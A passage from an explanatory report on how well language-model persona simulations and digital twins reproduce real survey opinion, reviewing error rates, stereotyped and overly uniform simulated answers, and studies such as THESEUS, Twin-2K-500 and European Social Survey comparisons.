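A Korean study unconnected to Verasight also found large errors. In *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel*, Kim and Cho (2026) gave about 8,000 personas each to Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and to EXAONE, from the Korean company LG, and compared the answers with a national in-home survey of media use. The overall error was 14 to 19 points, even though the main questions were simple ones, such as whether the person had ever used a messaging app or paid for online content. The models were much better at ranking services from most to least used, with correlations between 0.70 and 0.91. Such a simulation might correctly show a company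 which of two services is more popular, but the company shouldn't use the percentages to estimate market size.

### A stronger simulation

Morris and colleagues then tried to build the best simulated poll they could, called THESEUS. They drew 1,000 anonymous adult citizens from census records, added facts about each person's area, and used statistical models to predict five more traits, including party, ideology and 2024 vote. They fitted these models to about 15,000 interviews from Verasight's own panel, which they estimate would cost $65,000 to $70,000 to collect. For each profile, GPT-5.4 estimated the probability of every possible answer to each of 16 questions. Finally, they weighted the results as they would for a real poll.

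THESEUS had a mean absolute error of 6.6 points. By the measure used above, about 14% of its simulated respondents would have to change their answer to match the real polls. Its error was 2.1 points on Trump's approval rating and 1.8 on the generic ballot, close to what chance alone would produce in a real poll of 1,000 people. The error was 12.8 points on how much people had heard about the January 2026 American strike on Venezuela.

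This does improve on the earlier test's 14.5 points, but the two figures come from different questions, and all 16 of the new ones were about politics and policy. THESEUS also had two advantages. The interviews that supplied its personas' politics came from the same pool as the correct answers, so it did not have to handle differences between one company's panel and another's. The prompt also gave GPT-5.4 ranges, drawn up by people who know how surveys usually turn out, for how common "don't know" answers should be, for example 2–5% for presidential approval and 18–35% for obscure policies.

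Having the model reason through each profile before answering helped most, reducing the error from about 8.0 points to 6.7. GPT-5.4 did about as well as the smaller GPT-5.4-mini, and combining a GPT model with Claude made almost no difference. Adding news reports to the prompt made most answers worse. The personas responded as if the news were instructions about what to think, and all moved toward the same answer.

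### Why more simulated respondents did not help

Morris and colleagues also increased the number of simulated respondents from 500 to 5,000. The error went from 6.8 points to 6.7.

Suppose that 50% of the public supports a policy, but the model's probabilities imply 62%. With 500 simulated respondents, the result will vary by chance, usually falling between 58% and 66%. Results above and below 62% balance out, so the average error is 12 points. With 5,000 respondents, the usual range narrows to about 61% to 63%, but the average error is still 12 points.

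THESEUS had less random variation to remove because GPT-5.4 gave probabilities instead of picking single answers. The only remaining randomness came from which profiles the researchers drew.

Kim and Cho found the same thing in Korea. They divided their personas into 14 groups by sex and age, and raised the maximum group size from 150 to 600. The overall error changed by at most 0.2 points.

The usual margin of error therefore means very little for the simulated sample. A pollster would report a margin of about 1.4 points for a real random sample of 5,000 people, but using that figure for the simulated sample would greatly overstate its accuracy.

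### Errors within groups

Simulated samples are less accurate for particular groups, whose views many customers want to know. In Verasight's first test, the average error for the main demographic groups was about 8 points, and it reached 15 points for Black respondents on disapproval of Trump, according to FlowingData. The error for the smallest group was 30 points, but part of that may be due to chance in the real poll. A group that makes up 1% of a sample of 1,500 has only 15 people, so the poll's percentage for that group could easily be off by more than ten points.

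Chance does not explain the errors in THESEUS. They were largest when people were grouped by party affiliation. Morris and colleagues report errors of 13.8 points for Democrats, 11.7 for Republicans and 10.4 for independents, compared with 6.6 for the population as a whole. Simulated Democrats leaned too little to the left and simulated Republicans too little to the right, so their errors partly cancelled out in the overall figure. Errors by race and age were mostly in the high single digits.

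This problem differs from the one Pew found, where simulated groups were too far apart. The two tests used different questions, personas and models, so both findings may well be right. Users therefore can't correct the results by assuming that every simulation exaggerates group differences, or that every one understates them.

Kennedy and colleagues found that simulations were substantially less accurate for less common groups such as Black Republicans. Pollsters struggle to reach such groups, so simulation might otherwise be most valuable for them. Even if a model can predict how Republicans and Black Americans usually answer, it still has to predict how Black Republicans answer when those patterns conflict. Real surveys also include few of these people, which makes the model's errors hard to detect.

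### The 2026 Senate elections

Most of these tests use surveys conducted before the model answered, so the results could have been in its training data. An election avoids this problem if the researchers make their predictions in advance. Verasight did so for 14 competitive Senate races in 2026, using GPT-6-sol, a recent OpenAI model.

The researchers drew 1,000 personas per state from a table of about 21 million combinations of traits and places. They had adjusted the table to match the 2024 election result and Pew's 2026 figures on party identification. They finalized the predictions five weeks before the election and compared them with the polling averages at that point.

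| | Simulation | Polling averages |
|---|---|---|
| Root mean squared error on the margin | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average lean toward Republicans | 5.7 points | 3.8 points |
| Error that remains without the lean | 6.0 points | 5.1 points |
| Correct winners out of 14 | 9 | 10 |

The errors look larger than in other tests partly because they are measured on the margin between the two candidates. If a candidate is predicted to win by 54 to 46 and wins by 52 to 48, the error is two points on each candidate's share but four on the margin. An error of 8.3 points on the margin corresponds to about four points on each share.

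The third row is the error that remains after removing the average lean. Its square equals the squared overall error minus the squared average lean, so for the simulation it is the square root of 8.3² − 5.7², or about 6.0. About half of the polls' advantage therefore came from their smaller lean. The simulation's lean may be related to its personas, which were built to match the 2024 vote, although the polls leaned the same way without personas.

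These results are better for simulation than the report's title suggests. The simulation called only one fewer winner than the polling average, which combines several polls and is usually more accurate than a single one. A one-race difference across only 14 races is weak evidence that the average is more accurate. But voting is also close to the best case for simulation, because people's past votes predict their next one so well.

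The errors were largest where that guide was missing or weak. Verasight compared the simulated groups with a large CNN voter survey and found the biggest errors among young people, independents and people who had not voted in 2024. The simulation got the direction of most differences between groups right but understated their size.

### High scores and what they compare

The most impressive scores for simulated opinion outside the United States come from Chile. *Emulating Public Opinion* (González-Bustamante, Verelst and Cisternas, 2025) used a 2024 face-to-face survey of 1,482 people. Its 61% response rate makes it a much better yardstick than most surveys. The study built a persona for each participant and had four models answer 16 questions. For trust in political parties, three of the models gave the right answer for 94% of the people.

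The models may have scored this well simply by giving everyone the same answer. González-Bustamante and colleagues also report *precision*, the share of a model's predictions of each answer that are correct. They average these shares, weighting each answer by how common it is. Suppose that 94% of people distrust parties and a model predicts distrust for everybody. Its precision for "distrust" is 0.94, and this answer carries 94% of the weight. The other answers contribute nothing because the model never predicts them, so the overall precision is 0.94 × 0.94, or about 0.88. The reported precision is 0.883 for all three models, and the two GPT models' scores on trust in Congress fit the same pattern.

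If that is what happened, the models captured the useful fact that nearly all Chileans distrust their parties, but they missed the 6% who don't, and the simulated survey would have put trust in parties at zero. The researchers warn that accuracy can mislead when one answer is much more common than the others.

The scores were much lower when opinion was divided. On the state of the economy, a question with five possible answers, the first 13 models the researchers tried predicted 44% to 55% of people's answers correctly. Adding the person's political interest and ideology to the persona did not consistently help. Two consulting firms, Empiria Lab and Pular Consulting, funded the study, but its conclusions are cautious and it recommends further calibration and testing.

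Vendors make bolder claims. StatSocial's *Digital Twins Validation Benchmark Study 2* reports an average error of 3.3 points for simulated respondents built from data on more than 150 million American adults. StatSocial advertises this as "probability-panel accuracy", meaning that of a panel recruited at random. The study's own comparison lists an error of 1 to 3 points for such panels, slightly lower than the simulation's, and 5 to 6 points for panels that people sign up for themselves.

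Whether 3.3 points is good depends on how many answer options the questions have. On yes-or-no questions, about 3% of the simulated respondents would have to change their answer to match the real poll, but with six options about 10% would. StatSocial scored its simulated respondents against results from organisations such as Pew, Gallup, Nielsen and the Census Bureau. These are good benchmarks, but their results are widely published, and a model may have been trained on them. Verasight notes that a test on past results "cannot separate modelling skill from memory". A vendor could settle the matter by publishing its predictions before a survey takes place, together with every question it attempted.

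### Which questions come out well

The pattern is clearest in THESEUS's errors on individual questions. The last column of the table gives the share of simulated respondents who would have to change their answer for the simulated results to match the real poll.

| Question | Options | Mean absolute error | Would have to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote for Congress | 3 | 1.8 points | 3% |
| Approval of Trump | 3 | 2.1 points | 3% |
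| Is the military operation in Iran a good use of money? | 3 | 4.6 points | 7% |
| Pardons for the January 6 attack | 3 | 5.4 points | 8% |
| Easier immigration for skilled workers | 5 | 4.1 points | 10% |
| Statehood for Washington, DC | 3 | 8.8 points | 13% |
| Deporting all undocumented immigrants | 3 | 9.2 points | 14% |
| Tax cuts or social spending | 4 | 11.0 points | 22% |
| Willingness to vote for a new party | 5 | 10.1 points | 25% |
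| How much have you heard about the strike on Venezuela? | 5 | 12.8 points | 32% |

Morris and colleagues attribute this mainly to party loyalty. Party, ideology and past vote account for over 95% of the variation in presidential approval and the generic ballot, and the personas contained all three. The questions on Iran and Venezuela fit this explanation. Both concern recent military action under Trump, but a person's party is a good predictor of whether they think the money was well spent and a much weaker one of how closely they followed the news.

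Party loyalty can't be the whole explanation, because deportation and DC statehood also divide the parties sharply. The prompt may have contributed. It named DC statehood, budget tradeoffs, third-party reform and deportation policy as topics that many Americans have never considered, and told the model that "don't know" should often be the most likely answer for people who pay little attention to politics. Four of the five questions the model did worst on deal with these topics. The instruction may have produced too many "don't know" answers, or the researchers may have named these topics because the model was already doing badly on them. Running the same questions without the instruction would show whether it caused the errors.

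The questions from working pollsters show a similar divide. Morris and Leff found errors of 2.5 points on whether it is acceptable to restrict Black Lives Matter protests and 3.4 points on whether capitalism works for the average American. The error was only 3.8 points on whether people would like to visit a fictional theme park called "Trump Land". That question had not been polled repeatedly, so the model could not have memorised the answer, but it could infer a good deal from how each persona had voted.

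The largest errors were on questions where people's politics are a poor guide to their answers. They reached 33 points on whether employers respect online degrees as much as traditional ones, 30 on people's own experience of inadequate medical care, and 27 on whether customer service is changing for better or worse. Two people with the same age, income and voting record may have had very different medical care, and their profiles contain nothing the model could use to tell which of them had poor care. The error on a question about AI and jobs was also among the largest, at 29 points.

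The method is therefore least accurate where it would save the most work. Thousands of published polls already track presidential approval, so a simulated one adds little. A hospital that wants to know how many patients have received poor care usually has no such polls, and the simulation was off by 30 points on that question.

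## Why do simulated groups look more uniform and more stereotyped than real ones?

Besides the under-dispersion described earlier, simulated answers show *over-determination*, meaning that traits such as party or religion determine them far more than they determine real people's answers. Two real people of the same age, job, party and religion often disagree, but simulated respondents who share a persona mostly agree. Simulated respondents with different personas often disagree more than real people with those traits would.

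The invented example below shows the difference between the two faults, which are easy to confuse. Two groups of equal size rate their trust in AI companies from 1 to 5. The total variance (the average squared distance from the overall average) is the variance between the groups plus the variance within them.

| | Group averages | Standard deviation within each group | Total variance | Share explained by group |
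|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 2.8 and 3.2 | 1.0 | 1.04 | 4% |
| Under-dispersed simulation | 2.8 and 3.2 | 0.5 | 0.29 | 14% |
| Over-determined simulation | 2.0 and 4.0 | 0.2 | 1.04 | 96% |

The over-determined simulation has exactly as much overall variety as the real public, so checking the total spread would not reveal a problem. But a person's group is enough to predict nearly every answer. In the under-dispersed simulation, the groups are no further apart than in reality, but group membership still explains a larger share of the variance because people within each group disagree less.

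### Answers that follow the persona

*Answering the persona, not the person* built personas from 14,000 respondents to the European Social Survey, 500 from each of 28 countries. The survey draws random samples in each country. Each persona contained 31 of the person's own answers: their country, nine facts such as age and health, and 21 ratings of values such as following rules or caring for nature. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini then answered 15 other questions as that person, on subjects such as immigration, trust and climate change. The researchers used the same statistical method to predict the people's answers and the models' answers from those 31 items. The table gives the average results, with the variance of the real answers set at 100.

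| | Explained by the persona | Not explained | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 19.2 | 80.8 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61.7 | 25.5 | 87.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 46.8 | 14.7 | 61.5 |

The 31 facts in each profile account for only about a fifth of the variation in real answers. The rest comes from personal history, passing moods, misread questions and everything else the profile leaves out. Simulated answers have little of this other variation. GPT-5-mini's answers clearly vary less than people's. Gemini's have most of the total variation, and vary more than people's on six of the 15 questions, but their variation follows the persona.

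Some of the unexplained human variation is surely noise, since people answer carelessly or change their minds. But noise would have to make up more than three-quarters of the variation in a typical human answer to account for the whole gap with GPT-5-mini. Running the same persona repeatedly doesn't restore the missing variety. Two runs of GPT-5-mini gave different answers about 30% of the time, but this added only 12% as much variation as the persona leaves unexplained in people.

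The most lopsided results were for interest in politics. About 20% of the real respondents were "not at all interested", compared with 0.1% of the simulated ones. GPT-5-mini chose "quite interested" for 89% of its personas, while 33% of the real respondents gave that answer.

### Opinions that hang together too tightly

The same study measured how answers to different questions relate. Suppose a survey asks about taxes and AI regulation. If everyone who wants higher taxes also wants stricter AI rules, and nobody else does, the second question adds no information and the survey has one *effective dimension*. If the answers are unrelated, it has two. Most pairs fall in between. With a correlation of r, two questions have 2/(1 + r²) effective dimensions, so a correlation of 0.5 gives 1.6.

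The number of effective dimensions in n questions is n / (1 + (n − 1) × the average squared correlation between questions). The 15 questions had 9.67 effective dimensions among people, 5.03 with Gemini and 5.31 with GPT-5-mini. These figures imply a typical correlation between two questions of about 0.20 in people and 0.36 to 0.38 in the models. After seeing a few answers, someone could therefore guess the rest much more easily for a simulated respondent than for a real person.

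Political scientists use the term *constraint* for how well a person's view on one issue, such as abortion, predicts their view on another, such as taxes. The political scientist Philip Converse argued in 1964 that most people's opinions have little constraint. In his view, most people make up their minds issue by issue, and mainly those who follow politics closely hold a consistent set of views.

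Simulated publics have too much constraint in other surveys as well. Barrie and Cerina (2026), in *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*, compared 28 models with the 2024 General Social Survey on 52 questions about attitudes. One measure of constraint was how much of the variation in answers each respondent's position on a single scale could explain. The models had substantially more constraint than people. Adjusting for the traits in the personas reduced constraint far more in the models than in people, which suggests that those traits were linking the models' answers. The models also lacked the weaker patterns that complicate real opinion, such as (to invent an example) a group of people who are liberal about abortion and strict about crime.

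Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, found the same fault with three model families and three American surveys. In the simulated answers, opinions on unrelated issues, such as climate policy and veterans' health care, were 1.6 to 4.6 times as correlated as in real people's answers. Party explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation. The highest figures came from GPT-6.1-Sol, a recent OpenAI model, but it was also the only one that answered all of a persona's questions in a single call. *Shared Autoregressive Context Can Distort Relationships in Synthetic Data* (2026) treats this practice as a separate source of error, since a model that answers many questions in a row can base each answer on the earlier ones. This can't explain the European result, where the model received each question separately.

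### Divisions that real groups do not have

In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) tested two Claude models and two Llama models on 10 questions from the General Social Survey and 16 from the World Values Survey. The personas contained only demographics and, for the Americans, party and political views. For comparison, the researchers built a lookup table that returns the most common answer among real people with similar demographics.

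No model predicted individuals better than the table did. On the American questions, the table was right for 58.9% of people and the best model equalled it, while a simple regression reached 62.2%. On the World Values Survey, the table was right for 38.8% and the models for 17% to 25% when they gave a single answer. The comparison slightly favours the table, because it was built from real answers to the same questions, which people who use simulation usually lack. Still, it shows that role-playing a profile added nothing to what the profile already implied.

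Identity also affected the models' answers far more than it affects real people's. Political views explained about 1.5% of the real variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67% of the variation in a model's answers. The share of real Americans with "a great deal" of confidence in banks only ranged from 13% to 24% across seven political groups, but the simulation would make them look deeply divided.

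Chen and colleagues calculated how this would affect a marketing team looking for the group keenest on something. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the team would pick the wrong group in half of the American comparisons, and the typical gap between the highest and lowest groups would be 2.3 times its real size. Both figures are probably too high, because the real gaps come from the full surveys and the simulated ones from about 100 personas per question. When several groups are that small, chance alone produces a large gap between the highest and lowest. But chance can't account for the result on banks, because with 100 people in seven groups it would make politics appear to explain about 6% of the variation, not 67%.

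In both surveys, Claude Sonnet 4.6 exaggerated the influence of demographics more than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 did, so using a better model did not fix the problem.

### Where the distortions come from

The training text is one likely source of this uniformity and stereotyping. People who write about a group tend to mention what they think is typical of it, so an article on evangelical voters will probably discuss abortion and skip their disagreements about zoning. Chen and colleagues suggest that a model turns a profile into the "typical" response for it. This is an interpretation, since they did not examine the training data.

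The European study offers some indirect support, because the models relied heavily on whichever fact about the persona was closest in meaning to the question. When the question was about personal responsibility for reducing climate change, the rating for "caring for nature" made up 62% of the persona's power to explain GPT-5-mini's answers, but only 25% of its power to explain people's answers. Country was a better predictor of what people said. Stereotypes work in much the same way, since it is easy to imagine that nature lovers feel responsible for the climate, even though real nature lovers vary a great deal.

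The prompt can make this worse. A persona gives the model a few facts just before the question, and the model has little else to base its answer on. When the researchers removed the three most influential facts for each question, the persona-driven variation fell by about half, the share of the most common answer rose from 45% to 55%, and GPT-5-mini relied more on the remaining facts. However, the values always came right before the question, which may have given them extra weight, since the order of facts alone can change a model's answers.

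Prediction itself causes some of the loss of variety. A perfect forecaster who gave the average answer for each profile would reproduce only the human variation that the profile's traits explain, which is 19 out of 100 in the European data. All the variation in the forecaster's answers would follow the persona, even though the forecaster had no stereotypes. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026) reports that ordinary statistical predictors lose variety too. But the persona-driven variation was 47 with GPT-5-mini and 62 with Gemini, so these models must also exaggerate or misread what the traits imply.

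A model that always gives a group's most likely answer can exaggerate a small difference between groups or erase it. Suppose that 52% of Democrats and 48% of Republicans support a policy. Even if the model has learned these figures accurately, all of its simulated Democrats will support the policy and none of its simulated Republicans will. If the real figures are 60% and 55%, every simulated member of both parties will support it.

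Drawing answers at random according to their probabilities should in principle avoid this uniformity, but it makes little difference when a model puts nearly all the probability on one option. Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, found this with a 70-billion-parameter model trained on answers from the World Values Survey. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 changed fewer than 4% of the model's answers and hardly affected their spread.

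### Is the assistant training to blame?

Developers turn a base model into an assistant by training it further to give good answers, but a simulation needs the whole range of answers that people would give. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) compared the base and assistant versions of Qwen3-14B by asking each version 200 questions, ten times per question. The base version gave an average of 9.3 distinct answers per question, and the assistant version gave 3.6. Fewer distinct answers may be an improvement on these questions, which test factual knowledge, but the same narrowing would harm a survey.

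Kang (2026), in *User Simulation via Language Models*, argues that much of the reported failure of simulation comes from asking assistants to play a role. Kang says a base model has learned a "mixture of voices" from the many people who wrote its training text, and that the right method is to give it a life story, of the kind described earlier, and let it continue in that person's voice. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) supports Kang's point about assistants. In its tests on psychological experiments, assistant training made models worse at predicting human behaviour across model families and sizes, and the gap is growing in newer generations.

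Ziaei's study allows a fairly direct test because it includes a base model and further-trained versions of it. The table shows results for six World Values Survey questions in 12 countries. The spread is the ratio of standard deviations (1 would match people), and the last column gives the Wasserstein distance (lower is better).

| | Spread | Exact matches | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, base model | 1.22 | 50.3% | 0.52 |
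| After training to follow instructions | 0.59 | 51.2% | 0.71 |
| After more assistant training and training on survey answers | 0.50 | 57.9% | 0.55 |
| Always the most common answer to the question | 0 | 52.6% | – |

Training the model to follow instructions removed half of the spread in its answers and barely improved its accuracy, as Kang would predict. Of the 16 models tested, the base model also came closest to the real distributions, though by a small margin. But its answers were more spread out than people's, and it matched individuals less often than a rule that gives everyone the same answer. Random answers would also be widely spread, so the base model's spread doesn't show that it captures which people hold which views.

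The advantage also depends on the question. *SimBench* (2025) found that base models tend to be more accurate on questions where people disagree, and assistants on questions where they agree. Undoing part of the assistant training has no reliable effect on how varied the answers are. In *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*, removing the safety training raised the variance of one model's answers from 85% to 90% of the human level but lowered another's from 67% to 45%.

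None of this tests Kang's full proposal, because Ziaei gave the base model short persona descriptions instead of life stories. Bang and colleagues used life stories, but with assistant models. The stories made opinions on unrelated issues too loosely connected (0.66 times the human level in the main test), and the personas often contradicted their own earlier answers. Moon and colleagues combined life stories with base models and got the mixed results described earlier. The evidence supports attributing much of the lost variety to assistant training, but it does not yet show that base models with life stories avoid over-determination.

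### An attempted repair

Bang and colleagues started from Converse's observation that most people don't follow a party line on every issue. Besides the usual demographics and party, they give each persona a randomly drawn level of interest in politics, set of priorities among six values, such as tradition or security, and list of issues on which the persona departs from its party. The list is longer for personas that pay less attention to politics. For example, one persona is a strong Democrat who rarely follows politics, is somewhat more conservative on climate than most people who share his views, and is noticeably more liberal on regulating banks.

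Unlike simpler remedies, this method gives each persona random traits that stay with it. Raising the temperature or telling the model that people hold mixed views also weakens the correlations, but mostly by making each persona's answers less consistent. When real people in one survey answered again ten days later, they switched sides in 8.1% of cases. Personas with the simpler remedies switched in 15% to 18% of cases with the Qwen model, and those with random traits switched in 7.4%.

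In that test, opinions on unrelated issues were only 1.10 times as correlated as in people, compared with 1.73 times for ordinary personas. Bang and colleagues also measured the overall error in the correlations. Among methods whose personas were about equally consistent, the new method had an error of 1.65 and the best alternative had 2.15. A second sample of real people would have had an error of about 1.10. The new method had the lowest error in all six combinations of open model and survey.

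The main version of the method needs a poll that has already asked the question, because the researchers adjusted the simulated answers to match real results for each question, both overall and within each party. With Qwen, much of the improvement also didn't require the model to interpret the new traits. Adding the same random deviations directly to the ordinary personas' answers reduced the error to 1.74, nearly as low as with the full method. This shortcut hardly helped with Gemma, the other open model, so that model did contribute something.

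Results with GPT-6.1-Sol were mixed. When the researchers adjusted the answers within each party, telling the model that people hold mixed views worked better than the new personas. The deviations are also random, so even a perfect version would produce a realistic crowd but would not show which real Democrats are conservative on climate.

### Why some simulations shrink group differences

In Verasight's THESEUS test, described in the previous section, simulated Democrats and Republicans were both too close to the middle. This seems to contradict most of the evidence above, in which simulation pushes groups apart.

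Part of the conflict disappears when we separate the size of a gap between groups from the share of variation it explains. In the European study, the simulated groups were too close together, but their answers also depended too much on the persona. Differences between personas in political interest were only 21% to 28% of their expected size, because nearly all the personas were "quite interested". Yet the persona explained 41% to 44% of the remaining variation, compared with 21% in people.

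The same model can also exaggerate differences between personas on one question and shrink them on another. Gemini doubled the differences in how much personas trusted other people but reduced those in political interest to about a quarter. This is consistent with choosing the most likely answer each time, which can widen or close a gap depending on the real percentages.

THESEUS's result may be partly due to its method. It asked GPT-5.4 for the probability of every answer, which allows for dissenters in each party, and its prompt encouraged "don't know" answers. But Chen and colleagues also asked for probabilities and still found over-determination, so asking for probabilities can't be the whole explanation. To find out whether the methods explain the difference, someone would have to run the same personas and questions through both procedures.

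### Who loses when a group is flattened

A company that misjudges its customers' views loses money, but the customers are harmed too, as Angelina Wang, Jamie Morgenstern and John Dickerson argued in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025. According to Ziaei's summary of their article, models given a demographic identity harm the group by misportraying it and by flattening its internal diversity into a single stereotype.

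Suppose a city simulates its Black residents' views on policing instead of asking them. If most want reform and a minority want more patrols, a simulation that understates disagreement may show near-unanimous support for reform. The results would then leave out the minority's view, and because the city interviewed nobody, no resident would have had the chance to object. People who disagree with most of their own group are the most likely to be misrepresented in this way.

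Simulated answers also lose far more variety for some countries than for others. Ziaei's most accurate model kept 70% to 87% of the spread in human answers for the sample's wealthy Western countries, but only 11% for Nigeria. Its answers make Nigerians look almost unanimous on questions they disagree about.

*A Tale of Two Identities* compared 1,512 personas from three models with texts by people and found a related distortion in how personas are written. The models put far more emphasis on race and used more culturally coded language than the people did. In *Quantifying Risk of Epistemic Harm from the Use of AI Surrogates*, Khan, Sivakumar and colleagues use the term "epistemic injustice" for cases where models systematically misrepresent certain groups as sources of knowledge. Correct overall percentages don't remove this harm, since each group can still be misrepresented.

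## Can a digital twin predict what one person thinks?

Most of the personas described so far contain only a few facts about a person, which don't determine most of that person's opinions. A digital twin contains much more, such as the transcript of a long interview or the person's answers to hundreds of questions. Researchers disagree about whether the extra material lets a model predict what one individual thinks, and the results of two large American studies seem to conflict.

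### Twins built from two-hour interviews

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) gives an encouraging answer. In the summer of 2024, an AI interviewer spoke with 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. It asked for their life stories, then about more specific subjects, such as how they had been thinking about race. The participants also answered the General Social Survey, filled in a personality questionnaire, played games for real money and took part in five experiments. Two weeks later, they repeated everything except the interview.

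In the original version of the study, GPT-4o read each transcript and predicted that person's survey answers. The twins reproduced people's answers 85% as accurately as people reproduced their own two weeks later. Researchers still quote this well-known figure, for instance in *Conditional Endorsement* (2026), a simulation of how Canadians would judge their country's AI strategy.

The latest version, from 2026, uses Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and leaves out 27 survey questions that nearly repeated interview questions.

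| Prediction based on | Same answer as the person |
|---|---|
| Demographics | 60.4% |
| Answers to other survey questions | 69.3% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks apart | 79.5% |

Dividing 69.4 by 79.5 gives 87%, the current equivalent of the 85%. This ratio looks less impressive when compared with the 73% scored by a simple rule that uses no information about individuals. On 132 of the questions, giving everybody the most common answer matched 57.2% of the answers, while people matched themselves 78.8% of the time, and dividing the first figure by the second gives the 73%. A more informative measure is how much of the 19-point gap between the demographic twins and people's own consistency was closed by adding more data. The interview closed about half of it, and interview and survey answers together closed about two-thirds.

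Part of the gain comes from answers that are already in the transcript. Someone who says they are too ill to work, for example, has also revealed whether they have a job. Park and colleagues had Claude check the transcripts of 200 participants, and it found that the participants had stated the answers to about 10% of the survey questions and implied the answers to another 31%. Participants had stated or implied 70% of the answers about facts and behaviour, but only 26% of those about political attitudes and votes. Where the transcript gave no clear answer, twins built from interviews were still about five points more accurate than those built from demographics.

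An interview shorter than two hours may be enough to build a twin. Deleting a random 80% of each interview lowered accuracy only from 69.4% to 67.1%. Accuracy was 68.7% when a bullet-point summary replaced the full transcript, so the model seems to rely mainly on what people said rather than how they said it.

Three of the researchers founded Simile, which sells simulated consumers, and a fourth owns shares in it. They designed the study and collected the data before the company existed, but they revised the paper afterwards. The interviews remain private to protect the participants, which limits how far outsiders can check the results.

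### Nineteen new studies

A group based mostly at Columbia University reached the discouraging answer using Twin-2K-500, a public dataset in which more than 2,000 Americans answered over 500 questions, taking almost two and a half hours on average. More than half of the questions concern personality. The rest cover demographics, reasoning ability, attitudes to money and risk, well-known experiments on biases in judgement, and willingness to pay for products. In the first test of twins built from these data, accuracy was 72%, which is 88% of the rate at which people matched their own earlier answers.

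Peng and colleagues then invited the same people back for 19 new studies. They registered the studies and their 164 outcomes in advance, such as whether a person would share a news article or apply for a job. Between April and June 2025, 1,784 people took part, and twins run on GPT-4.1 answered the same questions. *Science Advances* published the results in 2026. *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* (Gupta, 2026), in *Science News*, described the results as a failure to replicate the views of the individuals the twins were modelled on.

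The table compares the twins with simpler alternatives on individual accuracy, which gives credit for near misses, and on the correlation across people. Both measures are explained at the start.

| | Individual accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Full twin | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| Demographics only | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| No personal information | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

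The difference in accuracy between full twins and twins given only demographics is too small to distinguish from chance. People's own consistency was about 0.82 on the older questionnaire, which only roughly indicates what a perfect twin would have scored on the new questions. The model without personal information has a correlation above zero because some studies showed participants different versions of a question, and the model responded to the differences.

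Full twins improved the correlation, but 0.197 is still low. A researcher could use two people's twins to guess which of them gave the higher answer to a question. If answers follow a bell curve, the guess would be right about 56% of the time with full twins and 55% with demographics, compared with 50% by chance.

Changing the model didn't help much. Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5, DeepSeek, Gemini 3 Pro and a version of GPT-4.1 trained on the Twin-2K-500 data. The best correlation, 0.232, came from ordinary GPT-4.1 at temperature zero. A summary one-tenth as long as the full set of answers worked about as well.

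### Why ranking improved and accuracy did not

Personal data can improve correlation while leaving accuracy almost unchanged. For one of the 164 outcomes, participants rated how much they felt a lack of control. Using the full personal data instead of demographics alone raised the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555, but raised the accuracy only from 0.892 to 0.907.

Peng and colleagues illustrate this with two people of similar background who rate their lack of control at 2 and 4 out of 7. Twins built from demographics might both answer 3, and full twins might answer 3 and 5. Every twin is one point off, so both kinds have an accuracy of 0.833, but only the full twins show which person feels less in control.

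There is also a mathematical reason, which applies even if someone corrects the level of the twins' answers. If a prediction has correlation r with people's answers, and its average and spread are as good as they can be, its typical error (the root mean squared error) is √(1 − r²) times the error from predicting the average for everyone. A correlation of 0.145 reduces the error by only 1%, 0.197 by 2%, and 0.555 by 17%, so twins' answers must correlate quite strongly with people's answers before accuracy improves noticeably. The 17% figure roughly fits the example, where the average miss fell from 10.8% of the scale to 9.3%, a reduction of about 14%.

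The small gain in accuracy across the 164 outcomes is about what one would expect from the small gain in correlation. Both measures indicate that the 500 answers did little to help the model predict how these people would respond to something new.

### How many people is a set of twins worth?

A researcher who only wants the average answer can ignore errors that cancel out between individuals. On a typical outcome in the Columbia studies, the twins' average answer differed from the people's by 0.352 standard deviations. Peng and colleagues describe the twins' average as roughly equivalent to asking ten people. The twins' squared error is about (0.352σ)², or 0.124σ², where σ is the standard deviation of people's answers. The average of n randomly chosen people has an expected squared error of σ²/n, or 0.1σ² for ten people.

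Solving the equation exactly gives eight people, and even that is probably too high. The calculation squares the average gap, but squaring each gap before averaging gives large gaps more weight. For example, gaps of 0.1 and 0.6 on two questions average 0.35, but their squares average 0.185, which is equivalent to asking roughly five people.

The twins do better when judged on individuals. The researchers trained XGBoost, a standard machine-learning program, on some participants' answers to each new question and used it to predict everyone else's. With the same personal data, it needed answers from about 75 people to match the twins' accuracy and about 180 to match their correlation. The twins had seen no answers to the new questions. Even with 650 people's answers, XGBoost's correlation stayed below 0.29. Much of the difficulty must therefore come from the personal data and people's unpredictability,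 so a better language model can't remove all of it.

When a good survey has already asked the question, its published results are a better guide to the average answer than twins are. Park and colleagues compared their participants' answers with the public 2022 General Social Survey. The shares of people giving each answer differed by 7.1 points in total variation distance. The difference from the participants' answers was 10.6 points for their best twins and 24.4 for twins built from demographics.

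### Five ways the twins differed from their people

Peng and colleagues sort the twins' errors into five distortions. They looked for these after seeing the disappointing results, so the evidence for them is more exploratory than the accuracy figures.

Twins' answers were too close to those the model would give without any personal information, a fault the researchers call *insufficient individuation*. The twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On a scale from 0 to 1, a twin's answer was on average 0.175 away from the model's answer without personal information and 0.252 away from the real person's. In one study, almost all the twins answered that their father had only finished high school.

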